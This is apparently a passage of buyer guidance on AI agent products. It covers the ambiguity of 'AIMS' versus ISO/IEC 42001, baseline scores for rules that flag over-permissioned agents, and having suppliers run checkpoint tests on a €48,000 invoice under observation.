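The acronym "AIMS" can also cause confusion, because it can mean either the IETF draft or the AI management system that ISO/IEC 42001 covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that the supplier has procedures for managing AI, but not that a particular agent asks for approval before making a payment.

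Test scores need a baseline. Zhao tested a set of rules for spotting agents with more permissions than they needed on 1,187 agent configurations. The rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, while flagging every agent scored 0.601. On two of the six data sources, the rules did slightly worse than flagging everything. A supplier that advertises a fraud detection score should therefore also give the score for holding every invoice.

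Finally, the buyer should ask the supplier to run the company's checkpoint tests on the €48,000 invoice while the buyer watches, and to hand over the resulting records. If the supplier refuses, the buyer should treat the feature as missing, whatever certificates the product has.
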